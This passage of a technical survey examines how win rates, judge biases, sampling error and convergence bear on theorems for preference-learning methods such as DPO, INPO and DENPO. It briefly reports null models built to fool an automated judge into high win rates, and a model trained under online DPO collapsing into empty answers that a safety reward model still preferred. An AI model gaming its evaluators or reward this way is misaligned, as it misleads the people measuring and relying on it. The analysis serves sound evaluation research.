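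The gap is also measured from the optimal policy, which nobody has. A win rate against GPT-4 Turbo gives, at best, a model's distance from GPT-4 Turbo. Subtracting two models' distances may show which has the smaller gap, but the size of either gap and the regret remain unknown.

Even the ranking of two models by win rate can depend on the opponent. Suppose model A has a reward of 2 on every prompt, and model B has a reward of 6 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, A wins 88% of comparisons and B wins 63%. Against an opponent with a reward of 5, A wins 5% and B wins 37%.

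Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of 20 models on AlpacaEval changes with the choice of opponent, and they attribute this to judges whose preferences are not transitive. When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models, its verdicts violated transitivity on 4% of instructions if the models differed clearly in strength and on 8% if all three were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% however close the models were. No cycles remained in the overall win rates once the judge had seen each pair in both orders. The example of A and B suggests a second cause, because the order reverses there even though the judge is perfectly consistent.

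Under the general preference model, win rates bear on the guarantee more directly, but they can only give a lower bound on the one-sided gap. If any opponent beats the policy 60% of the time, the gap is at least 0.1, leaving aside the KL terms. A high win rate against one opponent does not show that the gap is small.

### Sampling error

If each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 is either won or lost, a score of 29% has a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 805), or about 1.6 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way. These estimates are slightly pessimistic because AlpacaEval averages probabilities, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that the binomial formula tends to overstate the error of fractional scores. However, they leave out any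 error in the regression that produces the length-controlled score.

Two models that answer the same prompts tend to do well or badly on the same ones, so Miller recommends taking the difference prompt by prompt. With ρ for the correlation between the two sets of scores, the standard error becomes

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Its main examples are coding and mathematics benchmarks, so chat may differ. If the correlation is also 0.5 for chat, XPO's lead is 2.0 ± 3.1 points, or 0.10 ± 0.15 in units of reward. A lead of 2.0 points would need about 2,000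 prompts to be just significant, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 4,000.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. Wang finds that the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over many answers lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

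Neither technique accounts for the randomness of training, which is why Xie and colleagues warn about seeds. Suppose seed variation alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A comparison between one run of each algorithm then has a standard error of √(1.6² + 2 × 1.5²), or 2.7 points. Five runs of each reduce it to 1.9 or less. With unlimited prompts but only one run of each, it would still be 2.1. An interval computed from prompts alone therefore applies only to the two checkpoints compared, not to the algorithms that the theorems describe.

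Training can also go better or worse for reasons unrelated to a method's objective. Zhang and Ranganath found that how well the objective is optimized predicts performance better than the design choices that determine its solution. A small lead in win rate may therefore reflect easier optimization instead of better exploration.

### What the judge adds

The best-documented bias of language-model judges is a preference for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured it by asking GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's fixed opponent, to answer more briefly or in more detail. Against its usual answers, the model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be brief and 64.3% when asked for more detail. The simple conversion would turn that gap into a reward difference of 1.8, even though only the instruction about length changed.

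Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. This narrows GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but Claude 2.1's range only shrinks from 15 points to 12. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate moves from 23% to 29% when it is told to write at different lengths. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful, but the variation is larger than every gain from a bonus reported so far.

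Correcting for length can make the score less useful for testing a theorem. If the training labeller likes long answers, length is part of the reward, so removing its effect moves the score further from the quantity in the bound.

Judges can also be manipulated. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same irrelevant text to every prompt. The best of them reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Naively converting the 86.5% to a reward gap would put a model that answers nothing 1.9 units above GPT-4 Turbo, so a high win rate does not prove high reward. The result gives no reason to suspect the XPO or SE-POPO scores, however, because the text was designed to deceive the judge and ordinary persuasive phrases scored below 1%.

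More ordinary unreliability in a judge matters when differences are small. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same comparisons 50 times each, on 29 tasks. The preferred answer flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and the two judges agreed with each other on 76% of the tasks. Random reversals shrink a lead but don't create one. If every verdict had a 13.6% chance of being reversed, a true win rate of 90% would appear as 79%, and the reward difference calculated from it would be 1.3 instead of 2.2.

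Systematic judge errors can create a lead between models that people rate the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates. For comparisons, these are how often it agrees with people when they prefer the model's answer and how often it agrees when they prefer the opponent's. Suppose people prefer each of two models' answers to the opponent's 29% of the time, and the judge recognizes 80% of these wins for both models. When people prefer the opponent, the judge wrongly sides with the first model 20% of the time and with the second, whose answers are a little longer, 23% of the time. The measured win rates are then 37.4% and 39.5%, which gives the second model a lead of 2.1 points. Comparisons labelled by both people and the judge can be used to correct such errors. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions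 against assuming the same error rates for every model, and notes that even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

Adding prompts does not reduce this kind of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that in two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for the choice of judge and prompt wording. Part of this error cancels when the same judge compares two algorithms, because a lenient judge helps both, but a judge's preference for one model's style does not cancel. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists known biases, which besides length include preferences for the judge's own outputs and for whichever answer comes first.

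Changing the judge can change a model's score a lot without changing the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare the same models with GPT-4 Turbo, and all three ranked them in the same order. But Mistral Large scored 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. The simple conversion puts it 0.93 units of reward behind GPT-4 Turbo in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

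### The case for win rates

Still, Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. They require a score to meet two conditions. For a single pair of responses, it should rise with the probability that the model's response is preferred. Over many prompts, responses and opponents, each case should count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only averages of an increasing function of the preference probability meet both conditions. These include the plain win rate, which averages the probability itself, and the theorems' average reward under Bradley–Terry, which averages the log-odds.

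The plain version has the advantage of needing no reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also notes that a pairwise win rate is well defined whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. When preferences are cyclic, there is no average reward to report instead.

Benchmark win rates also agree well with human rankings. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the original AlpacaEval was validated on 20,000 human annotations. Dubois and colleagues report that controlling for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With a different set of 20 models, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.950 when every model was compared with the same fixed opponent and 0.964 when every model was compared with every other.

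This is strong evidence that the benchmarks can tell good chat models from poor ones, but much weaker evidence that a two-point difference is meaningful. Scores on the leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues used run from about 2% to 50%, and a benchmark can order models almost perfectly across that range while ordering those with similar scores at random. Human rankings have the same weakness. Messing cites a finding that dropping 0.003% of the votes in Chatbot Arena is enough to change which model comes first.

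### Win rates that could test a bound

For its win rates to bear on a theorem, a report would have to use the training labeller as the judge, as Chen and colleagues did, or publish a sample of comparisons labelled by both the judge and the training labeller. It would also have to give the judge's probability for each pair in both orders, β, and each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so that readers could calculate differences in the regularized objective. Finally, it would have to include several training runs per algorithm and state which sources of randomness its intervals cover.

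How useful a win rate is for estimating regret depends mostly on the opponent. GPT-4 Turbo has no special role in the theorems, but a policy trained by the same method on far more labels could stand in for the optimal policy. No policy has a higher objective value than the optimal one, so the measured shortfall in objective value against this opponent is a lower bound on the suboptimality gap, up to sampling error.

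With such an opponent, an experimenter could even use a benchmark of ordinary size to distinguish between rates. Suppose a policy trails the opponent by 1 unit of reward on every prompt, with equal KL divergences, and so wins 27% of the time. After four times as many labels, a gap that shrinks like 1/√n would be 0.5, for a win rate of 38%. A gap that shrinks like 1/n would be 0.25, for a win rate of 44%. On 805 prompts these predictions are more than three standard errors apart, so a few training runs should be enough. Nearer the optimum, the predictions are too close for this to work. If the gap starts at 0.1, they are 48.8% and 49.4% after quadrupling the labels, and an experimenter would need to measure the reward itself, for example with a gold reward model treated as the truth.

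## Convergence over successive training rounds

A convergence theorem guarantees that a policy approaches the optimum or the equilibrium over successive training rounds. Depending on the theorem, that policy is the average of all policies so far, the best of them, or the last. Developers deploy a single checkpoint, usually the last one or the one that scores best on held-out prompts, so a guarantee for the average may not apply to the deployed model.

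The distinction matters most for self-play methods, which train a model against itself under the general preference model. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, score each response by its win rate against the current policy, r_t(y) = P(y beats π_t), and reweight the policy accordingly:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r_t(y)/η) / Z_t

Here η sets how strongly each update penalizes moving away from the previous policy, so a small η means large steps. Under Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) with exact updates, the uniform mixture of all policies approaches a Nash equilibrium. Deploying the mixture would mean keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic. Their practical algorithm returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

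### Why the last policy can keep circling

In the cyclic population described earlier, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. A learner that always switches to the best response to its previous policy goes from A to B to C and back to A. Each policy beats its predecessor in two thirds of comparisons, yet each has a duality gap of 1/3, while an equal mixture of the three has a gap of zero.

Against an opponent who always answers C, the same learner wins 67%, then 33%, then 50% of the time, and the sequence repeats. The equilibrium policy wins 50%. Moving from "always A" to the equilibrium therefore lowers the win rate against this opponent by 17 percentage points, even though the duality gap falls to zero. This is why theorems about self-play bound the duality gap and not a win rate.

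Smaller steps don't cure the circling. In each round, the KL divergence between the equilibrium π⋆ and the current policy changes by

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − P(π⋆ beats π_t)/η

In the cyclic population, π⋆ wins exactly half the time against every policy, so the last term is 1/(2η). Since Z_t is the average of exp(r_t/η) over the policy's own responses, and a policy beats itself half the time, log Z_t is at least 1/(2η). The divergence therefore never shrinks, and the last policy moves away from the equilibrium even as the average policy approaches it.

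Rosset and colleagues also prove that an exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one with probability at least 1/2 + η · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). They call this monotonic improvement, but the circling learner keeps improving in this sense without ever converging. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can stop the drift. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with the reference policy before each update, and its guarantee applies to the last policy.

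### Direct Nash Optimization, repeated

The practical version of DNO samples several responses per prompt and has a stronger model rate them alongside its own answer. It then keeps pairs with clearly different ratings and runs a DPO update on them, with the current policy as the reference. Rosset and colleagues applied it in 2024 to Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% after one round, 21% after two and 25% after three.

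Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the method and knew of no earlier independent attempt. They trained two models for three rounds, each round on a different third of the prompts, with GPT-4o or a larger open-weight model as annotator. GPT-4o judged all the results. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Annotator | Opponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
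| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 31.71 | 39.01 | 41.57 | 45.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4-0613 | 49.64 | 61.44 | 64.87 | 70.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 31.71 | 37.35 | 40.01 | 40.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4-0613 | 49.64 | 56.95 | 58.55 | 58.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.77 | 9.94 | 13.62 | 18.44 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4-0613 | 18.40 | 33.62 | 38.67 | 38.20 |
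| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | 6.77 | 16.40 | 14.29 | 16.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | 18.40 | 38.72 | 39.16 | 38.71 |

All four runs end well above their starting point, which replicates the 2024 finding that the method raises win rates. The pattern of gains across rounds is much less consistent. The Mistral model annotated by GPT-4o gains 3.2, 3.7 and then 4.8 points against GPT-4o, but with the older GPT-4 as the opponent, the same three checkpoints stop improving after round two. With open-weight annotators, the first round brings most of the gain and the third almost none.

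These results come from single runs, and the standard error of a raw win rate is up to 1.9 points. A separate run of the full method on Llama, using the ablation configuration, ended at 43.90% instead of 45.32%. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings in half of these runs, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output. Mistral's answers grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506 over the three rounds with GPT-4o, far outside the range where a length correction is easy to trust.

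### Self-Play Preference Optimization

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduces SPPO, which starts from the same reweighting but fits it by regression, moving the log-ratio between the new and old policies towards each response's estimated win rate. The theorem for SPPO bounds the duality gap of the average policy, assuming that the policy class can solve every regression exactly.

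There is little later evidence on SPPO. Tsai and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and finished at 31.28%, slightly below the starting 31.71%. They tried only two learning rates, so they draw no conclusion about the method. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticizes the regression itself because the size of the preference margin doesn't depend on how similar in meaning the two responses are. It proposes a variant that adjusts the margin for that similarity.

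### Exploration in Nash learning

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), also from 2024, adds a KL penalty to the game. Tsai and colleagues report that its original run, starting from a Llama-3-8B model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6%. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that without deliberate exploration, such a method can fail to find rare good responses, in the same way as online DPO.

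They construct a problem in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every INPO policy up to round T keeps a duality gap above some constant, provided that

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. For δ = 1/2, this allows about 19 samples without progress at β = 0.05, 34,000 at β = 0.02 and 9 billion at β = 0.01.

Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer. Each round has three steps:

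1. The algorithm collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each response beats the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to these win rates, with an extra term that rewards high probability on the learner's own recent responses.
3. It chooses a new explorer whose responses would best expose a disagreement between the new policy and some alternative that the data haven't yet ruled out.

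Unlike XPO's bonus, the extra term keeps the learner near its previous policy and leaves the search for new responses to the explorer.

With this design, regret grows like √T, and the bound has no factor exponential in 1/β. The algorithm returns either the uniform mixture or the policy with the smallest gap, so the theorem again gives no guarantee for the last policy. The algorithm also needs a very large number of labels. Round t takes roughly t³ comparisons, for a total of about 26 million over 100 rounds. Since T rounds use about T⁴/4 labels, the average gap shrinks only like n^(−1/8) in the total number of labels n, and halving it takes 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimize the batch size and leave reducing it to future work.

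A variant called Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) achieves logarithmic regret with more powerful tools. It fits a preference function to all labels, plays the equilibrium of the estimated game, and picks as the second response the one whose comparison with the learner's response is most uncertain. The sum of its duality gaps is at most of order

d · log(T|𝒫|/δ) / β

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference functions and d is their eluder coefficient, which plays the same role as the eluder dimension in the greedy bound. As in the other fast-rate proofs, the gap is at most proportional to the squared estimation error, here with a factor of 4/β. An appendix states the result with an additional factor of log T. For linear preference functions, such coefficients typically grow like log T themselves, so (log T)² is the safer reading.

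BENPO's bound improves on the one for greedy sampling by avoiding exp(1/β), which would be e⁴⁰⁰ at the experiments' default β of 0.0025. With d = 10, log|𝒫| = 100, δ = 0.05 and the constants from the proof, BENPO's bound at that β still becomes informative only after about 15 million rounds. Before then, even a learner that never departs from the reference policy satisfies it.

### Testing the exploratory method

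Nan and colleagues ran neither ENPO nor BENPO on a language model. They tested Direct ENPO (DENPO), which trains the explorer to favour responses whose probability rose most in the learner's latest update. Solving the explorer's objective gives

explorer ∝ π_{t−1} · (π_t/π_{t−1})^(1/b)

with b for the strength of its KL penalty. For b below 1, the explorer carries the last update further in the same direction. The part of ENPO that records what earlier comparisons have already settled has disappeared, so DENPO doesn't search for uncertainty in the way the theorem requires.

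The step size also differs. It is about 0.005 in the ENPO theorem at β = 0.0025, but 133 by default in the experiment. With the theorem's step size, a response that always wins gains 0.5% per round in probability relative to one that always loses, so three rounds would leave the model almost unchanged.

All methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a reward model supplying the preferences. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs. "Large step" means eight times the default step size and a quarter of the default β.

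| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.83 | 28.61 | 36.40 |
| XPO | 47.06 ± 1.46 | 40.75 ± 0.59 | 45.33 ± 2.57 |
| INPO, default | 53.69 ± 0.38 | 45.81 ± 0.52 | 50.83 ± 1.85 |
| DENPO, default | 52.03 ± 1.34 | 44.29 ± 0.84 | 50.70 ± 2.08 |
| INPO, large step | 30.24 ± 2.40 | 26.77 ± 1.62 | 17.67 ± 5.39 |
| DENPO, large step | 58.33 ± 1.00 | 47.93 ± 1.49 | 55.10 ± 2.17 |

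At the default setting, DENPO scores slightly below INPO on all three. With larger steps, DENPO improves while INPO falls below the starting model. This is strong evidence that DENPO is more stable. It is weaker evidence that exploration helps, because the comparison changes both the explorer and the term that keeps the learner near its previous policy, and that term alone could produce the same stability.

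The best DENPO setting leads the best INPO setting by 4.6, 2.1 and 4.3 points. With three runs each, only the 4.6-point lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. Nan and colleagues also picked the best of four step sizes using the same benchmarks. DENPO needs fewer labels. After two rounds and 320,000 preference queries, it reaches 56.2% with GPT-4o mini as judge, while INPO reaches 53.7% after three rounds and 600,000 queries. But DENPO needs about twice as many GPU-hours per round.

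The scores also do not test the exponential lower bound for INPO. Under that bound, INPO could stagnate for more than 10⁴² samples at β = 0.0025, but default INPO gains 19 points within three rounds, so the starting model is evidently far from the hard case in the proof.

### Choosing pairs for faster optimization

A different kind of convergence theorem concerns gradient updates, with labels assumed to be unlimited. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, track how far the reward differences implied by a DPO policy lie from the true ones. For rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, they prove that after T updates the error is at most

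- 0.588^T when both responses come from a uniform distribution, and
- 0.611^(2^T − 1) when a second set of pairs contrasts responses that the policy has come to favour with ones it has come to disfavour.

After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. Pairs with a large reward difference lie on the flat part of the logistic curve and produce weaker gradients, so uniform sampling corrects some errors more slowly than others. Sampling those pairs more often evens out the correction speeds, and a suitable step size then removes almost all of the error at once. Uniform sampling provably can't match this rate on a problem with three responses.

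In simulated bandits, the predicted separation is clear with exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the separation is smaller and the curves level off at the noise level, in line with another theorem that guarantees fast progress only down to that level. The simulations measure progress by the number of gradient updates, as in the theorem.

Language models provide a looser test. Shi and colleagues approximated their sampler by combining the token scores of the current and reference policies, and trained for three rounds on two datasets. A fixed reward model supplied the labels and also judged the win rates against the reference policy, shown here on test prompts:

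| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 80.3 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| New sampler | 71.9 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

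The new sampler finishes with the highest score on both datasets, beating ordinary DPO by 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 on Iterative-Prompt. Simply drawing both responses from the current policy accounts for most of that margin, gaining 5.0 and 4.5 points, although Shi and colleagues' analysis assigns this method the same slow rate as ordinary DPO. The new sampler adds a further 2.4 and 0.9 points, but only the Safe-RLHF gain is well beyond the variation between the three seeds. The seeds differ only after round one, so they understate the full variation. Under the same analysis, drawing one response from each policy should also be fast, but it beats sampling from the current policy in only two of the four columns.

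### Fitting a rate to three rounds

Most of these experiments end after three rounds, and three points can't identify a rate. The series in which Llama 3.1 70B annotates for the 8B model, scored against GPT-4-0613, looks the most like textbook convergence: 56.95, 58.55, 58.91. Nobody knows what the equilibrium policy would score against that opponent, so a fit has to estimate the limit L along with the constant c. Least squares gives:

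| Round | Measured | L − c/t | L − c/√t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.95 | 56.97 | 57.00 |
| 2 | 58.55 | 58.47 | 58.40 |
| 3 | 58.91 | 58.97 | 59.02 |
| 10 | – | 59.67 | 60.26 |
| 100 | – | 59.94 | 61.30 |
| Limit | – | 59.97 | 61.77 |

The 1/t curve fits the three scores to within 0.08 points and the 1/√t curve to within 0.15. A single score has a standard error of well over a point, so this difference in fit is too small to favor either curve. Even a single run of a hundred rounds wouldn't distinguish them, because their predictions would still be only 1.4 points apart. A straight line that never levels off also fits the scores to within 0.42 points, so the data don't establish that there is a limit.

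Comparing successive gains avoids estimating L and c. If the shortfall from the limit shrinks like 1/t, the gain in round three should be a third of the gain in round two. If it shrinks like 1/√t, the ratio should be 0.44. In the series just fitted, the ratio is 0.23. For the Llama model annotated by GPT-4o, it is about 1.5 against either opponent. For the Mistral model with the same annotator, it is 1.3 against one opponent and slightly negative against the other. Because each score has an error of a point or two, none of these ratios favours one theorem over another.

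### Runs of six rounds

Longer runs of Nash methods are rare. Rosset and colleagues' largest run had six rounds and raised Orca-2.5's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33%. It also used about ten times as many prompts as their three-round run, so the higher final score doesn't show how much the extra rounds contributed or whether the model had plateaued.

Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run from round three to round six, to match DENPO's computing cost, and the scores fell:

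| | Starting model | Best checkpoint of the run | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini as judge | 34.83 | 54.04 | 45.56 |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 28.61 | 45.22 | 37.84 |
| MT-Bench | 6.64 | 7.08 | 6.66 |
| Arena-Hard | 36.40 | 51.8 | 33.8 |

On Arena-Hard, the last policy is worse than the starting model, while the best policy is 15 points better. A guarantee for the best policy could hold throughout such a run without protecting a developer who deploys the last one. The decline doesn't refute INPO's convergence theory, because benchmark scores are not duality gaps and the updates are not exact. It may also be atypical, since there was only one seed. The later rounds must have repeated some prompts, because six rounds of 20,000 exceed the roughly 64,000 in UltraFeedback, the dataset used here. DENPO stopped after three rounds with its average scores still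 rising, so it is unclear whether it would have avoided the same decline.

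## Gains as the number of preference labels grows

An algorithm that saves labels at a budget of 10,000 may save none at a million. Whether the saving lasts matters to anyone with a large labelling budget, and it also helps distinguish between theorems, because a bound with a smaller constant and a bound with a faster rate imply different results at large budgets. The difference is easiest to see on a plot of performance against the number of labels, with the labels on a logarithmic scale.

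### Three patterns on a logarithmic axis

Suppose a baseline needs N labels to match what a better learner achieves with n. The gain in label efficiency is N/n, and the horizontal distance between the two curves is log(N/n). With a constant-factor saving, N = c·n, so the distance never changes and the curves are parallel. With a better rate, N grows like a power of n greater than one, and the curves diverge. If the better learner only has a head start of m labels, N = n + m, and the curves meet. In this example all three patterns begin with a tenfold gain:

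| Labels used by the better learner | Constant factor, N = 10n | Better rate, N = n²/100 | Head start, N = n + 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 (gain 10) | 10,000 (gain 10) | 10,000 (gain 10) |
| 10,000 | 100,000 (gain 10) | 1,000,000 (gain 100) | 19,000 (gain 1.9) |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 (gain 10) | 100,000,000 (gain 1,000) | 109,000 (gain 1.1) |

A comparison at one budget can't tell these apart.

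The theorems discussed earlier predict all three patterns. Choosing a better opponent for each comparison removes a factor exponential in the reward range but does not change the 1/√n rate, so the curves are parallel. When one algorithm's gap shrinks like 1/n and another's like 1/√n, their curves diverge. The argument for optimistic exploration mostly predicts a head start, because a passive learner can learn from the rare good response as well as any other learner once it has found it. At small β, as in the example against online DPO, that head start can last longer than most experiments.

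The gain has to be measured by comparing how many labels each learner needs to reach the same score. If the baseline's gap is 10/√n and the better learner always needs a tenth as many labels to reach the same gap, its lead at equal numbers of labels falls from 0.22 at 1,000 labels to 0.02 at 100,000. This measure can also mislead, because when the baseline levels off, the number of labels it needs to match a better score rises sharply, and the measured gain grows without any improvement in the better learner's rate.

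### A tenfold saving on a Gemma model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, claims the largest gain so far. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had not been through RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation, all from an internal repository.

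Every label came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The simulator draws each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability. The win rate was computed with the same simulator, as the average probability that the trained model's response is preferred to the starting model's. Using one simulator for both labels and scores suits a test of the theorems, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores.

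The four algorithms receive labels in batches of 64, one label per prompt:

| Algorithm | Responses compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | One reward model and then one policy, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest policy | Both retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Two random ones out of 16 from the current policy | Both adjusted after every batch |
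| Information-directed exploration | The most informative pair out of 16 from the current policy | As in online RLHF, plus an ensemble of 100 reward estimates |

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks on top of the reward model, each separately initialized at random. For each of the 120 possible pairs, every network predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. This may not be the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the label can't help tell which networks are wrong, but if half predict 90% and half predict 10%, it indicates which half is wrong. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, a prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive"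 and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

This tenfold gain reflects every difference between the fourth algorithm and the first, including some that have little to do with exploration. The offline policy trains on two ordered pairs per label, which are one random pair of responses in both orders. The online policies train on eight ordered pairs per label, four from the labelled prompt and four from a fresh, unlabelled one. Most of these eight pairs compare a response with a high estimated reward to one with a low estimated reward. The extra training requires more computing time but no more labels, so the saving in labels is real. However, offline RLHF might also have gained from some of this extra training.

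Comparing the third algorithm with the fourth isolates exploration much better. The other main difference between them is that the third turns the model's internal representation into a reward with a linear layer and the fourth does so with a small network, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change didn't help the other algorithms. They attribute large gains to both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration. Periodic RLHF doesn't help at 20,000 labels because it is the same algorithm as offline RLHF up to 25,600 labels.

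### When online training collapses

An online learner can also lose what it has gained. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improve for a number of batches and then "tank". Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoids the fall, but both gave worse results than their own remedy, a small constant ε that they call an affirmative nudge. For a response Y compared with Y′, the policy update multiplies the gradient of log π(Y) by

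P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction. Take a pair with a predicted 70% to 30% split. Without the nudge, the two responses get weights of +0.2 and −0.2. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that log-probabilities have no lower limit, so updates can lower a poor response's log-probability indefinitely. The probability this frees may go to text that nobody has compared with anything. The nudge shifts probability towards responses the model already gives.

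Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, recorded an extreme collapse under online DPO. They trained Gemma-2B with labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, and checked 16 responses at intervals:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 |
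| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 |

By the end the model said nothing at all, and its win rate under Beaver was above 70%.

Collapse makes label curves harder to interpret. If an efficient but unstable learner collapses at 50,000 labels, its curve will meet the baseline's as though its advantage had only been an early one, although the cause is faulty optimization and not a lack of information in later labels. Collapse also distorts averages. One of Oh and colleagues' settings has a mean win rate of 0.737 with a standard deviation of 0.387 over three seeds, which is what two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give. The rival method averaged 0.965 there, so its 23-point lead is probably due to one failed run.

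### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues project that their algorithm will need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. To get there, they fitted the same form to the win rates of both algorithms:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The parameter a is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b controls how fast the loss rate, 1 − w, shrinks. Let b₁ belong to exploration and b₀ to offline RLHF. Setting the two win rates equal and solving for the offline labels N gives

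N ∝ n^(b₁/b₀), so the gain N/n ∝ n^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

The gain follows the diverging pattern. It grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000, as the number of labels n grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, so b₁/b₀ = 1 + log 100/log 50, or about 2.2.

For comparison, replacing a 1/√n rate with 1/n would double the exponent and give a gain of 500 at a million labels. The fit is similar, but it doesn't test those theorems, which bound the suboptimality gap in a fixed regularized objective. Asghari and colleagues have no such objective, because they penalize departure from a moving average of the policy itself. They also prove no regret bound from which a ratio of 2.2 could follow.

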